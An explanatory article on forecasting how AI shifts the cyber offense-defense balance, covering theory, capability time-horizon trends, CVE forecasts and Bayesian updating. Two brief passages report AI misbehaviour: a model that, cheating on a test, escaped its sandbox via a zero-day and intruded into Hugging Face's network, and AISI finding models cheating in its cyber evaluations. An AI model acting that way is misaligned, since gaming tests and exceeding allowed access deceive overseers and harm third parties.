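# Forecasting shifts in the cyber offense-defense balance: AI model releases versus capability trends

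## What is the offense-defense balance, and what would count as a shift?

The cyber offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed against a computer system with those a defender needs to prevent it. AI affects both, because attackers and defenders can each use a model that reads code, finds mistakes in it and carries out long technical tasks. A headline release is a new model that its developer, the press or governments present as a change in what attackers could do. When one is announced, forecasters already have the capability trend, a curve fitted to the test results of successive leading models. The announcement may add little to that evidence if the curve pointed to a model of roughly that strength at roughly that date, but it may add a good deal if the model's results lie far above the curve.

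The forecast also needs to specify what it is predicting, because two people can agree that "AI will shift the balance toward offense" while expecting quite different things to happen.

### From armies to computers

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why states that want only to be left alone still arm against one another, and argued that part of the answer is how easy attack is relative to defense. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether striking first is an advantage, given the forces both sides already have.

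Later writers mostly kept the question of cost. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. They treated the advantage of striking first as a separate concept. The same ratio applies to computers if "take territory" is replaced with whatever an intruder is after.

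The concept of an offense-defense balance applies awkwardly to cyber operations. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) argued that an assessment must include what the operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, the cyberattack by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. In a policy brief on the same research, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton estimates that the attack set the nuclear program back by less than three months and probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, which would give defense the advantage on cost. But both sides valued the program so highly that the attack still looked worth making. Slayton concludes that the balance is meaningful only for a particular kind of operation, with particular goals, between particular adversaries.

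Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists other meanings of the term, including the extent of damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubts that a single definition is feasible and considers it more useful to ask which way AI shifts the balance than which side is ahead. Forecasters can predict a change in the balance without knowing its current level. Under the cost definition, a shift is a change in the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's cost for a specified kind of attack on a specified kind of target.

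### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Suppose 5,000 organizations use Quillbox, an invented program, to exchange documents. One of its programmers makes a mistake that, under an unusual condition, lets a stranger read files without logging in. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. Nobody notices it for two years.

In March a criminal group finds the flaw, writes an exploit (code or input that makes use of a vulnerability), and starts stealing documents. Quillbox now has a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of it or has a fix. Some writers use the term for any flaw that an attacker has found and the vendor has not, even if no attack has happened. In April an investigator at one of the victims traces the theft to Quillbox and alerts the vendor. A week later the vendor releases a patch, and the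 flaw gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

For many of the 5,000 users, the danger begins after the patch is released. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that it is public and patched but still open on every system whose owner has not installed the update. Attackers who could not have found the flaw themselves can now read about it and study the fix. By June, several groups are using it against organizations that the first group did not attack.

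So a defender can lose by failing to find a flaw before the attacker does or by failing to install the fix. An AI model might help with either task, and the two kinds of help could affect the balance differently.

### When both sides spend more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that if attackers and defenders get better at finding flaws by the same amount, the change favors attackers when both sides start from low levels of investment and defenders when both start from high levels.

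Their argument for software uses a simple formula. A system contains *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender effort *D*, with one unit of effort buying one expected discovery. The attacker wants flaws that the defender has missed, and can expect to hold this many:

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has not found. With ten flaws in the system, the formula gives these values:

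| Defender's effort | Zero-days held by an attacker who matches that effort | Attacker's effort needed to expect one zero-day | Attacker's cost per unit of defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | no effort is enough | – |

The attacker's relative advantage is greatest when both sides do an intermediate amount of searching for flaws. When both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds stays useful. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. Because attackers go to the gap, a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as valuable as a wall along half of it.

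They treat better automated tools as extra effort on both sides, so AI follows this curve, hurting defenders at first and then helping them. Nobody knows *N* for real software, so forecasters can't tell which half of the table a given program is in.

The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, which AI may well change. If attackers and defenders run similar models, they may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap helps the defender. But Lohn points out that the attacker is shut out only if the defender finds everything the attacker does. In Lohn's example, a defensive system finds and fixes a million likely weaknesses and an inferior attacking system finds only a thousand, yet the attacker still has a way in if just one of the thousand is not among the million. Garfinkel and Dafoe also hold *N* fixed, though it can change. Their hopeful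 long-run case requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers add them, and AI is speeding up the programmers too.

The least realistic assumption is that once a defender finds a flaw, it gets closed. Quillbox's April patch did nothing for users who had not installed it by June. This gap is central to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), which argues that reasoning about scale assumes defenders invest more as danger rises, when a large share of companies do not. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. The companies that don't invest, which the paper calls "trailing-edge organizations," benefit somewhat when Google or Apple secures the products they buy, but they also run old and home-made software that no large vendor maintains. Attackers'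 effort rises while theirs barely changes, so they may never reach the part of the curve that favors defense.

### Capability, access, use and harm

Warnings about AI and hacking tend not to distinguish between what a model can do, who has access to it, who uses it in attacks, and what harm results, even though one can change without the others.

A forecaster who correctly predicts the month in which a model first finds flaws as well as a human expert still doesn't know who will have access to it. Lohn sketches three possibilities: a few organizations keep the best models to themselves, they sell access and try to police it, or the models spread so widely that nobody can restrict them. The formula gives an idea of how much access matters. In the ten-flaw system, if both sides begin at one unit of effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days. The same new tool, raising whoever has it to five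 units, would raise that figure to 2.5 if both sides had it and to 4.5 if only the attacker did, but lower it to 0.5 if only the defender did.

A forecast can be right about which capabilities attackers will have access to and wrong about whether they will use them, because attackers may not need them. Lohn points out that a better model does not help when a weaker one is good enough for the task, and simple attacks often work. Murphy and Stone think that a shortage of skilled labor limits the number of attacks today, since there are far more vulnerable companies than people trained to break into them, and fear of arrest deters some of those people. If they are right, a model that does routine work cheaply could change attackers' behavior more than one that finds brilliant exploits, and a forecaster who watched only the hardest tests would miss that change.

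Even someone who can predict an attacker's capability, access and use may misjudge the harm. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows, and anyone who had foreseen all three might reasonably have expected it to cause more than a delay of under three months. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes a recent case in which an AI model, trying to cheat on a test, found a zero-day in the sandbox meant to contain it and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost at once with the help of its own AI agents, which no one could have predicted from the intruding model's capability alone.

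Uncertainty compounds at each step between a new capability and any resulting damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster sees a 90% chance that a capability will arrive by a given date, a 60% chance that criminals will get access if it does, a 50% chance that they will use it at scale if they have access, and a 40% chance that losses will visibly rise if they do. The chance of the whole sequence is about 11%. This is why strong evidence about a model's abilities can justify only a modest change in a forecast about damage.

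### Why finding flaws helps both sides

Knowing who has access to a capability does not settle whether it favors offense or defense. Lohn collected eighteen arguments from the literature on cyber conflict, nine for each side, and asked how AI would affect each one.

Defenders have the advantage of designing the networks they protect. They can observe everything on those networks, put as much computing power there as they can afford, and limit in advance how much damage an attack could do. They also outnumber attackers and share what they learn. Attackers have to get past every layer of protection, which takes time, and they act outside the law and at some risk of retaliation. But attackers need only one success, can choose the victim, the moment and the goal, and can find targets easily. Defenders also have to keep their systems running, wait for approvals, live with the same mistake repeated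 across many programs, and depend on shared components whose failure affects everyone who uses them.

If both sides have a model that is good at finding flaws, Quillbox's vendor can run it on the code before release, so that the mistake never reaches a customer. Murphy and Stone describe a real case in which Google's AI system found a bug in SQLite, a database engine, that human reviewers had missed, early enough to fix it before release. The defender also has an advantage during an intrusion. A company can scan a gigabyte of its own software whenever it likes, while an intruder who scanned it in place or sent it elsewhere for scanning would risk discovery. The defender loses this advantage with open-source software, which anyone can download and search at home for as long as they like. If the flaw is in a shared component, one discovery exposes many targets.

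Attackers and defenders have different work to do after they discover a flaw. An attacker has to turn it into an exploit, while a defender has to write a patch, make sure it breaks nothing, and get it installed everywhere. Lohn notes that installing a patch has historically taken much longer than writing it, and that administrators have reasons to be slow. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many sectors. AI that tests updates might therefore help defenders more than AI that writes them. A model that only speeds up discovery could leave slow-moving defenders with more known, unpatched flaws.

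CSET's summary of this research gives no single answer on whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. Defenders could gain more if AI reliably does the routine work that overwhelms them and if they keep pace with faster discoveries. Other analysts are more definite. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defense gains more from automation because offense depends on creative deception. A 2025 report by Caleb Withers for the think tank CNAS finds that AI has so far helped defenders but that more autonomous systems could shift the balance toward attackers. Much of the disagreement is over which tasks AI will take on next, and results from later models can settle that. Test scores are little help in predicting whether defenders will act on what the models find, because that depends on their organizations.

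### What a shift would look like in the data

Nobody observes the offense-defense balance directly. The data are worst on the attacker's side of the ratio, where Lohn reports that published estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. Forecasters therefore have to infer the balance from outcomes, but each of the usual outcomes also changes for reasons unrelated to relative cost.

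The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can rise without a shift toward offense, although it is the most natural measure to check. It will tend to rise as the world writes more software and as investigators get better at noticing attacks. It can also rise because defense has improved. Lohn observes that attackers have been relying more on zero-days, possibly because better-prepared targets no longer fall to known methods. If so, a forecaster who treated every increase in zero-days as a gain for offense would be wrong about the direction of the shift.

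The time from disclosure to attack measures how quickly attackers exploit n-days, but not how quickly defenders patch them. Suppose attackers used to need thirty days and now need five. Defenders who still take forty days to patch are worse off, while those who have cut their time from forty days to four are better off than before. Averages also leave out flaws that nobody attacked, and the measure fits zero-days poorly because the attack comes before the disclosure.

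Intrusions are closer to what people care about, and their number is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts at $1,000 each and 2% succeed. That gives 20 intrusions at $50,000 each. Later, cheap AI labor cuts the cost of an attempt to $100 and attackers make 4,000 of them, while better defenses lower the success rate to 0.5%. There are still 20 intrusions, and defenders are stopping a larger share of attempts, but each intrusion now costs the attacker $20,000. Unless defenders' costs have fallen at least as far, the balance has moved toward offense.

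Financial losses depend on who the victims are, whether they kept backups and whether they paid, and one very large theft can dominate a year's total. Part of the damage falls on customers and never appears in the company's accounts. Losses may also stay flat only because defenders are spending more. Murphy and Stone cite a projection of $213 billion in worldwide security spending for 2025. If defenders had to double that spending to keep losses flat, while attackers spent no more than before, the balance would have shifted toward offense, but a graph of losses would not show it. A claim that the balance has shifted therefore needs at least one data series on outcomes and one on effort, both for the same kind of target. Because attackers' budgets are hard to observe, the effort series will usually be defenders' spending or the time they take to patch.

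## How well have capability trends predicted later models?

Forecasters lean on the capability trend because test results for a new model often come out within days of its release, while data on intrusions and losses are noisy and arrive late. Published trends correctly predicted that leading models would soon handle much longer hacking tasks. Their estimates of how much longer have varied widely, and most of those that can be compared with later models have turned out too low.

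### How researchers build a cyber time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering. Researchers collect tasks with a clear test of success and find out how long each one takes a human expert. Then they run a model on all of them. Models solve most tasks that take people a few minutes and fail most that take days, so an S-shaped curve describes the results fairly well:

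$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b\,(\log_2 t \,-\, \log_2 h)}}$$

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply success drops each time the task doubles in length. For a hypothetical model with *h* at two hours and *b* at 0.7, the curve gives a 67% chance of success on a task that takes an expert one hour, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The model's time horizon is two hours at 50% reliability but only half an hour at 80%. Two studies of the same model can therefore report horizons that differ fourfold simply because they use different reliability thresholds.

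For the trend, researchers keep the models that were the best available when they came out, plot each one's horizon against its release date, and fit an exponential:

$$H(m) = H_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *m* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time in months. The horizon grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks, which take experts from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that took an expert six minutes, and that task length was doubling about every five months.

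*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AISI's own suite of self-contained tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. At 80% reliability, and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI says the fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law."

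### The published doubling times

In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, an estimate the AI Security Institute (AISI) had made in November. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, but AISI did not publish it until May. Anyone outside AISI who used the official figure that spring was assuming a growth rate only a little over half of AISI's own estimate. By the time AISI published the new figure, two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already performed well above both trends.

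Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus put the doubling time at 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for software engineering. AISI fitted a trend to METR's results for leading models since late 2024 and got 4.2 months.

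| Estimate | Doubling time in months | Growth in a year | Months to go from a one-hour horizon to forty hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times | 52 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times | 43 |
| METR's first estimate (software) | 7 | 3.3 times | 37 |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times | 30 |
| Peters, mid-2025 | 5 | 5.3 times | 27 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 5.9 times | 25 |
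| METR's results since late 2024, fitted by AISI (software) | 4.2 | 7.2 times | 22 |

The horizon more than doubles within a year in every row, so a forecaster who used any of them would have got the direction right. But the choice of row greatly affects the predicted dates. Models take more than four years to get from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill an expert's working week on the slowest cyber estimate, and about two years on the fastest.

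The assumed doubling time also determines how surprising a new model looks. Suppose a model released a year after Sonnet 4.5 reaches 94 minutes, up from Sonnet 4.5's 16. A forecaster who expects a doubling every 4.7 months would find it exactly on trend and have no reason to change the forecast. One who expects a doubling every eight months would have predicted 45 minutes, so the model would be more than eight months ahead of schedule and would be a reason to revise the forecast.

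AISI's blog listed no new doubling time between May and late October 2026. That summer, AISI published an analysis of how its choice of token limit affects the doubling time, which gives forecasters reason to doubt that a single doubling time exists.

### What moves the curve

The start year accounts for most of the difference between Lyptus's two figures, since both come from the same study. The full series runs from GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of 30 seconds, to early 2026, when the horizon was a little over three hours. That is about eight and a half doublings in seven years, or one every 9.8 months. A fit that starts in 2024 leaves out the slow early years. It uses fewer models but is closer to how developers build them now, whereas the full series averages over systems built in quite different ways. The data don't show which fit will better describe the next two years. Both underestimated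 the two newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research.

With so few models, one unusual release could change the whole trend line. AISI checked for this by refitting its February curve with each model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the fit didn't depend heavily on any one model, but it can't show whether the next model will come from the same process as the earlier ones. A forecaster who took 4.1 to 5.0 months as the range of plausible futures would have been overconfident. That range excludes the eight-month doubling time that AISI itself had estimated only three months earlier, and forecasters could not have used it to foresee the next two models.

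A test suite also stops working as a measure once models pass nearly everything in it. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Mythos Preview solved all six every time with the limit in place. Without failures, the S-curve can't show where a model's success begins to fall, so a true horizon of fifteen hours and one of sixty would produce much the same scores on tasks of twelve hours or less. A result like this is therefore a lower bound on the model's horizon. If AISI kept running the same suite, the measured trend would flatten however fast the models were improving.

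The token limit has the largest measured effect. Lyptus first gave GPT-5.3 Codex two million tokens per task and found a horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the same model had ten million. At the 5.7-month doubling time in Lyptus's trend, a gain of that size would take about ten months of new model releases.

A token limit that held back every model equally would lower the whole curve without changing the doubling time. This was roughly the case until late 2025, when a bigger budget rarely helped because many models lost track of the task and mostly wasted the extra tokens. Working with the company Irregular, AISI found that since November 2025 leading models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that raising the limit therefore changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The Decoder's *UK's AI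 Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that newer models gain more from a higher limit. The measured growth rate thus depends partly on the budget the evaluator picks.

Suppose, for illustration, that under a tight token limit an old model has a horizon of one hour and a model released a year later has a horizon of four. The doubling time is six months. If a generous budget raises the old model's horizon to an hour and a half and the new one's to twelve hours, the doubling time falls to four months. Both figures are correct, but they describe attackers with different budgets. Because the offense-defense balance depends on cost, a forecaster should ask which budget fits the attacker in question. A criminal who tries thousands of small companies may use few tokens on each, while a government after one valuable target can use far more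 than AISI's 2.5 million. AISI uses up to 100 million in its simulated attacks on whole networks.

If every task took experts half as long as the researchers thought, every model's horizon would halve but the doubling time would not change. An error only in the human times for the longest tasks, where AISI has the fewest timings, would change the doubling time because only the newest models solve those tasks.

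In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test. New models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of the tasks in AISI's token-limit study. The average horizon can therefore rise even as models get worse at some particular kind of work that an attacker needs.

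### Checking old curves against new models

Peters's curve from mid-2025 put the time horizon at six minutes, doubling every five months. At that rate it should have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 came out. Lyptus measured their time horizons at 3.1 and 3.2 hours, about ten times as long.

Taken at face value, that means the horizon doubled every seven weeks. But Lyptus tested old and new models with the same method and found growth nowhere near that fast, so most of the gap must come from differences in measurement. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, had already listed weaknesses in the first study, including its single-shot evaluations, which gave a model one try at a task. The two studies found similar doubling times, 5 and 5.7 months, but very different horizon lengths. Someone who took the starting point from one study and the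 later result from the other would have reported a dramatic break in the trend that was mostly due to the change of test. Comparing a new model with a trend is meaningful only when the same group measured both in the same way.

Comparisons within a single suite are fairer, and there too newer models have mostly exceeded the trend. AISI's estimate of the rate of progress rose between November and February, the next two models beat the faster estimate, and the newest models in Lyptus's data were above its trend lines. These cases are not independent, since they involve overlapping sets of models from a few companies over a few months. The method also has some bias toward showing faster progress, because a model that fails to beat the existing record never becomes a point on the curve, and a disappointing release only lengthens the wait for the next record. Still, if straightforward extrapolation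 had been too high as often as too low, one would expect at least one clear overestimate.

AISI's own expectations have also been too low. After Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026, AISI built harder simulations with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer."

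Nobody can score that expectation properly, because it came without a date or a probability. It does show that access to the models and the test's design was not enough to foresee how long the test would last. The jump from no successes to success on every attempt is harder to interpret, because a pass-or-fail simulation gives no time horizon. If GPT-5.6 Sol fell only slightly short of the skill required, a modest improvement could have been enough. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

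### A forecast with numbers attached

Few forecasts in this field come with stated probabilities and a public outcome. One exception is the yearly forecast by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) of how many new security flaws (CVEs) will be published. That number depends on much besides AI, but the forecast is a good test of how well a trend fitted to past years predicts later ones when conditions change.

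FIRST predicted 41,000 to 50,000 CVEs for 2025, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025). Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives the year's total as 48,185, which is within that range. SecurityBrief reported that FIRST put the average error of its annual predictions at 7.48%.

For 2026, FIRST's median was 59,427. The year passed that figure before the end of September.

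| Date in 2026 | Forecast for the whole year, or count so far |
|---|---|
| February | FIRST forecasts a median of 59,427 |
| May | Jerry Gamblin, a vulnerability researcher, projects 65,632 |
| June | FIRST raises its forecast to about 66,000 |
| September | Count passes 67,000; experts project 96,000 |
| Mid-November | Count stands at 97,664 or 100,222, depending on who counts |

The June revision comes from Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*. Greig (2026), in *Google*, took the September figures from a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives both November counts, the higher from the security company VulnCheck and the lower from the tracking site CVE.ICU. The September projection held for only about seven weeks, although it was made with almost nine months of data.

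FIRST had not ruled this out. Its 90% interval ran from 30,012 to 117,673, and it called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible," as SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reported in February. The count may also exceed the upper limit by the end of December. It rose by about 30,000 between CISA's report and mid-November, and another 20,000 would be enough. The wide interval reflects the uncertainty, but a security team can't plan much with a range whose top is almost four times its bottom. FIRST's medians for the following years were lower still, 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, so it expected close to no growth and allowed for a surge almost entirely in the upper tail of its forecast.

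The reasons for the miss changed during the year. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributed almost all of the excess from January to April to two organizations that had stepped up their cataloguing. GitHub went from 785 CVEs in the same months of 2025 to 4,313, largely by assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had already announced elsewhere. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837. Flaws found by AI made up less than 1% of the total, so the spring figures were not evidence of an AI surge, though Gamblin expected AI-assisted searching to matter much more in the second half of the year. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of what the company saw to AI-assisted searching, in remarks that Cornelißen quotes.

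The size of the error also depends heavily on which forecast is used as the baseline. Gamblin calculated that CVEs through April were 46% above forecast, a figure repeated in press reports, using a projection of 43,757 for the year instead of FIRST's published median of 59,427. Spreading FIRST's median over the months in the same proportions gives about 18,800 CVEs for the first four months. The actual number was 20,293, only 8% more. Measured against FIRST's forecast, the one most people had read, the trend held up reasonably well through April but failed badly over the summer, when monthly disclosures climbed past 10,000.

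Both the May projection and FIRST's June revision corrected for the growth that had already happened and allowed for little more. Gamblin's model assumed that publishing practices would stay as they were in the spring, and Gamblin warned that the total might be lower if GitHub finished its backlog. A model trained on past counts can't account for many people being about to get a much better tool for finding bugs. Someone watching the capability trend might have anticipated this and raised the CVE forecast, but working out how far to raise it would have required guessing how many researchers would adopt the tools and how soon.

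### Expert judgment without a curve

The alternative to extrapolation is asking experts, and one of the clearest tests of their forecasts comes from biology. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity and biology experts when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the time the institute published the study that summer.

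One virology test is weak evidence of how well security experts would forecast hacking tests, and experts in a field may not be experts in AI progress. But the virology experts were off by at least five years, while a forecaster who used AISI's eight-month doubling time when 4.7 months was correct would be a little over eight months behind after a year. By that comparison, even a crude curve whose start year and token limit were chosen by someone else is a much better starting point than an informed guess, provided the forecaster makes the range of uncertainty wider above the curve than below it.

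## How much should one release change a forecast?

How much a release changes a forecast should depend on how far it departs from the capability trend. A model that arrives when the trend predicted may be alarming, but its arrival was already part of the forecast.

That distance can be small even for a heavily promoted model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "a new generation of intelligence." Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its trend line for record-setting reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering) was rising by 14 points a year. The line stood at 165.2 at the start of September 2026 and 167.2 in late October. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra entered the index between those dates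 with a score of 166. That put it at most about a month ahead of or behind the line, so anyone who had trusted the line had almost no reason to revise a forecast of general capability.

Astra's hacking skill could still have been surprising. OpenAI called the model "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To judge whether that result is surprising, a forecaster needs a trend for cyber results specifically, and a perfect score gives only a lower bound on how far the model is from that trend.

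### Three readings of a high result

A result well above the trend may be ordinary scatter from luck in training or testing, in which case later models will return to the old trend. It may be a one-time jump, after which models keep the gain but improve at the old pace. Or it may be the start of faster improvement, in which case later models will rise further and further above the old trend. An early short-term forecasting method by Harrison and Stevens makes the same distinction. It gives separate probabilities to passing disturbances, changes of level and changes of slope, and revises them with each new data point.

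Older technologies show that progress can stall or speed up after a large jump. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was roughly 400 years ahead of trend, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years (Grace, *Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020). A material discovered in 1987 put the record temperature for superconduction 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

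The Great Eastern also shows how much the result depends on the choice of curve. The 400-year figure comes from assuming that ship sizes were growing exponentially. Naval ships of the period fit a curve that bends upward more steeply, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 seems to have brought both a jump in AI capabilities and faster progress afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both on three of four measures, with progress becoming two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well, though, so even eighteen months of later data did not establish whether progress had jumped or accelerated smoothly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that progress comes from separate breakthroughs that each level off, so a plateau would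 follow a jump unless there was another breakthrough. The paper, published in February, predicted a plateau in the near future. The record score on Epoch's index has risen by about ten points since then.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far one result should shift a forecaster's belief that the trend has broken, whether by a jump or by a change of rate:

$$\text{odds of a break after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{density of the result if the trend has broken}}{\text{density of the result if it has not}}$$

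This example uses invented numbers. A new model arrives 7 months ahead of trend. Past models' arrival dates have varied around the trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. If the trend had broken, the standard deviation would be 6 months. Before the release, the forecaster put the chance of a break at 10%.

For a bell curve centered on the trend with standard deviation σ, the density at *x* months is

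$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With *x* = 7, this gives 0.0032 if the trend has not broken (σ = 2.5) and 0.0337 if it has (σ = 6), so the result is 10.6 times as likely under a break. Before the release, the odds that the trend had broken were 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 10.6 raises the odds to 1.18, which is a probability of 1.18 / (1 + 1.18), or about 54%.

Now suppose the tests can place the model only to within a standard deviation of 3 months. Independent errors add as squares, so the spreads become

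$$\sqrt{2.5^2 + 3^2} = 3.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{6^2 + 3^2} = 6.7$$

The densities at 7 months are now 0.0205 and 0.0345, a ratio of only 1.68. This raises the odds of a break from 0.111 to 0.187, which is a probability of about 16%.

With measurement error included, the same headline figure is 1.8 standard deviations from the line instead of 2.8, so it is unremarkable. Measurement errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months around its central estimate of 7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3. However, a forecaster could count the error twice. The 2.5 months in the example is scatter in the models' true capabilities. Scatter calculated from published scores already includes the measurement error of earlier models, so the forecaster should add only the extra error in the new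 result, for instance because the model scored close to the maximum on the tests.

Most people would probably guess higher than 16%. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu ran three experiments on how well people notice that an underlying process has changed. Participants reacted mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it, a habit that Li, Massey and Wu (2025) call system neglect in *Learning to detect change*. They overreacted most often when change was rare and signals were noisy, as in the second half of the example, and underreacted most often when change was frequent and signals were precise. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of how often trends break, because always discounting surprises won't correct the bias.

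### How often trends break

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden leaps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measured each leap by how early the progress came, which is also how forecasters measure distance from trend. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were clear leaps of a century or more. AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps. But it did not count leaps of less than ten years, so a seven-month lead would not have registered. Smaller leaps are presumably more common, so the prior probability that a model is a few months ahead of trend could be higher than 1.4%.

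A closer comparison is Epoch's index, which lists 23 record-setting models from March 2023 to June 2026 and one well-supported break in the trend, the arrival of reasoning models. That suggests a prior of about 4% that a record-setting model marks a break, though one event is very little evidence. A forecaster who knows before the release that a laboratory has changed its training method might reasonably start much higher.

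| Chance of a break before the release | After a result 7 months ahead, measured exactly | After the same result with 3 months of measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 31% | 7% |
| 10% | 54% | 16% |
| 30% | 82% | 42% |

The same study offers some evidence on whether a leap brings a faster rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a leap. Grace concludes that a leap makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. A forecaster who has just seen a leap needs to know how often leaps come with a change of pace, which the fourteen-in-fifteen figure doesn't measure. AI Impacts counted 88 leaps of ten years or more, so that share may be as low as one in six, which is still well above the chance of a change of pace at an ordinary data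 point.

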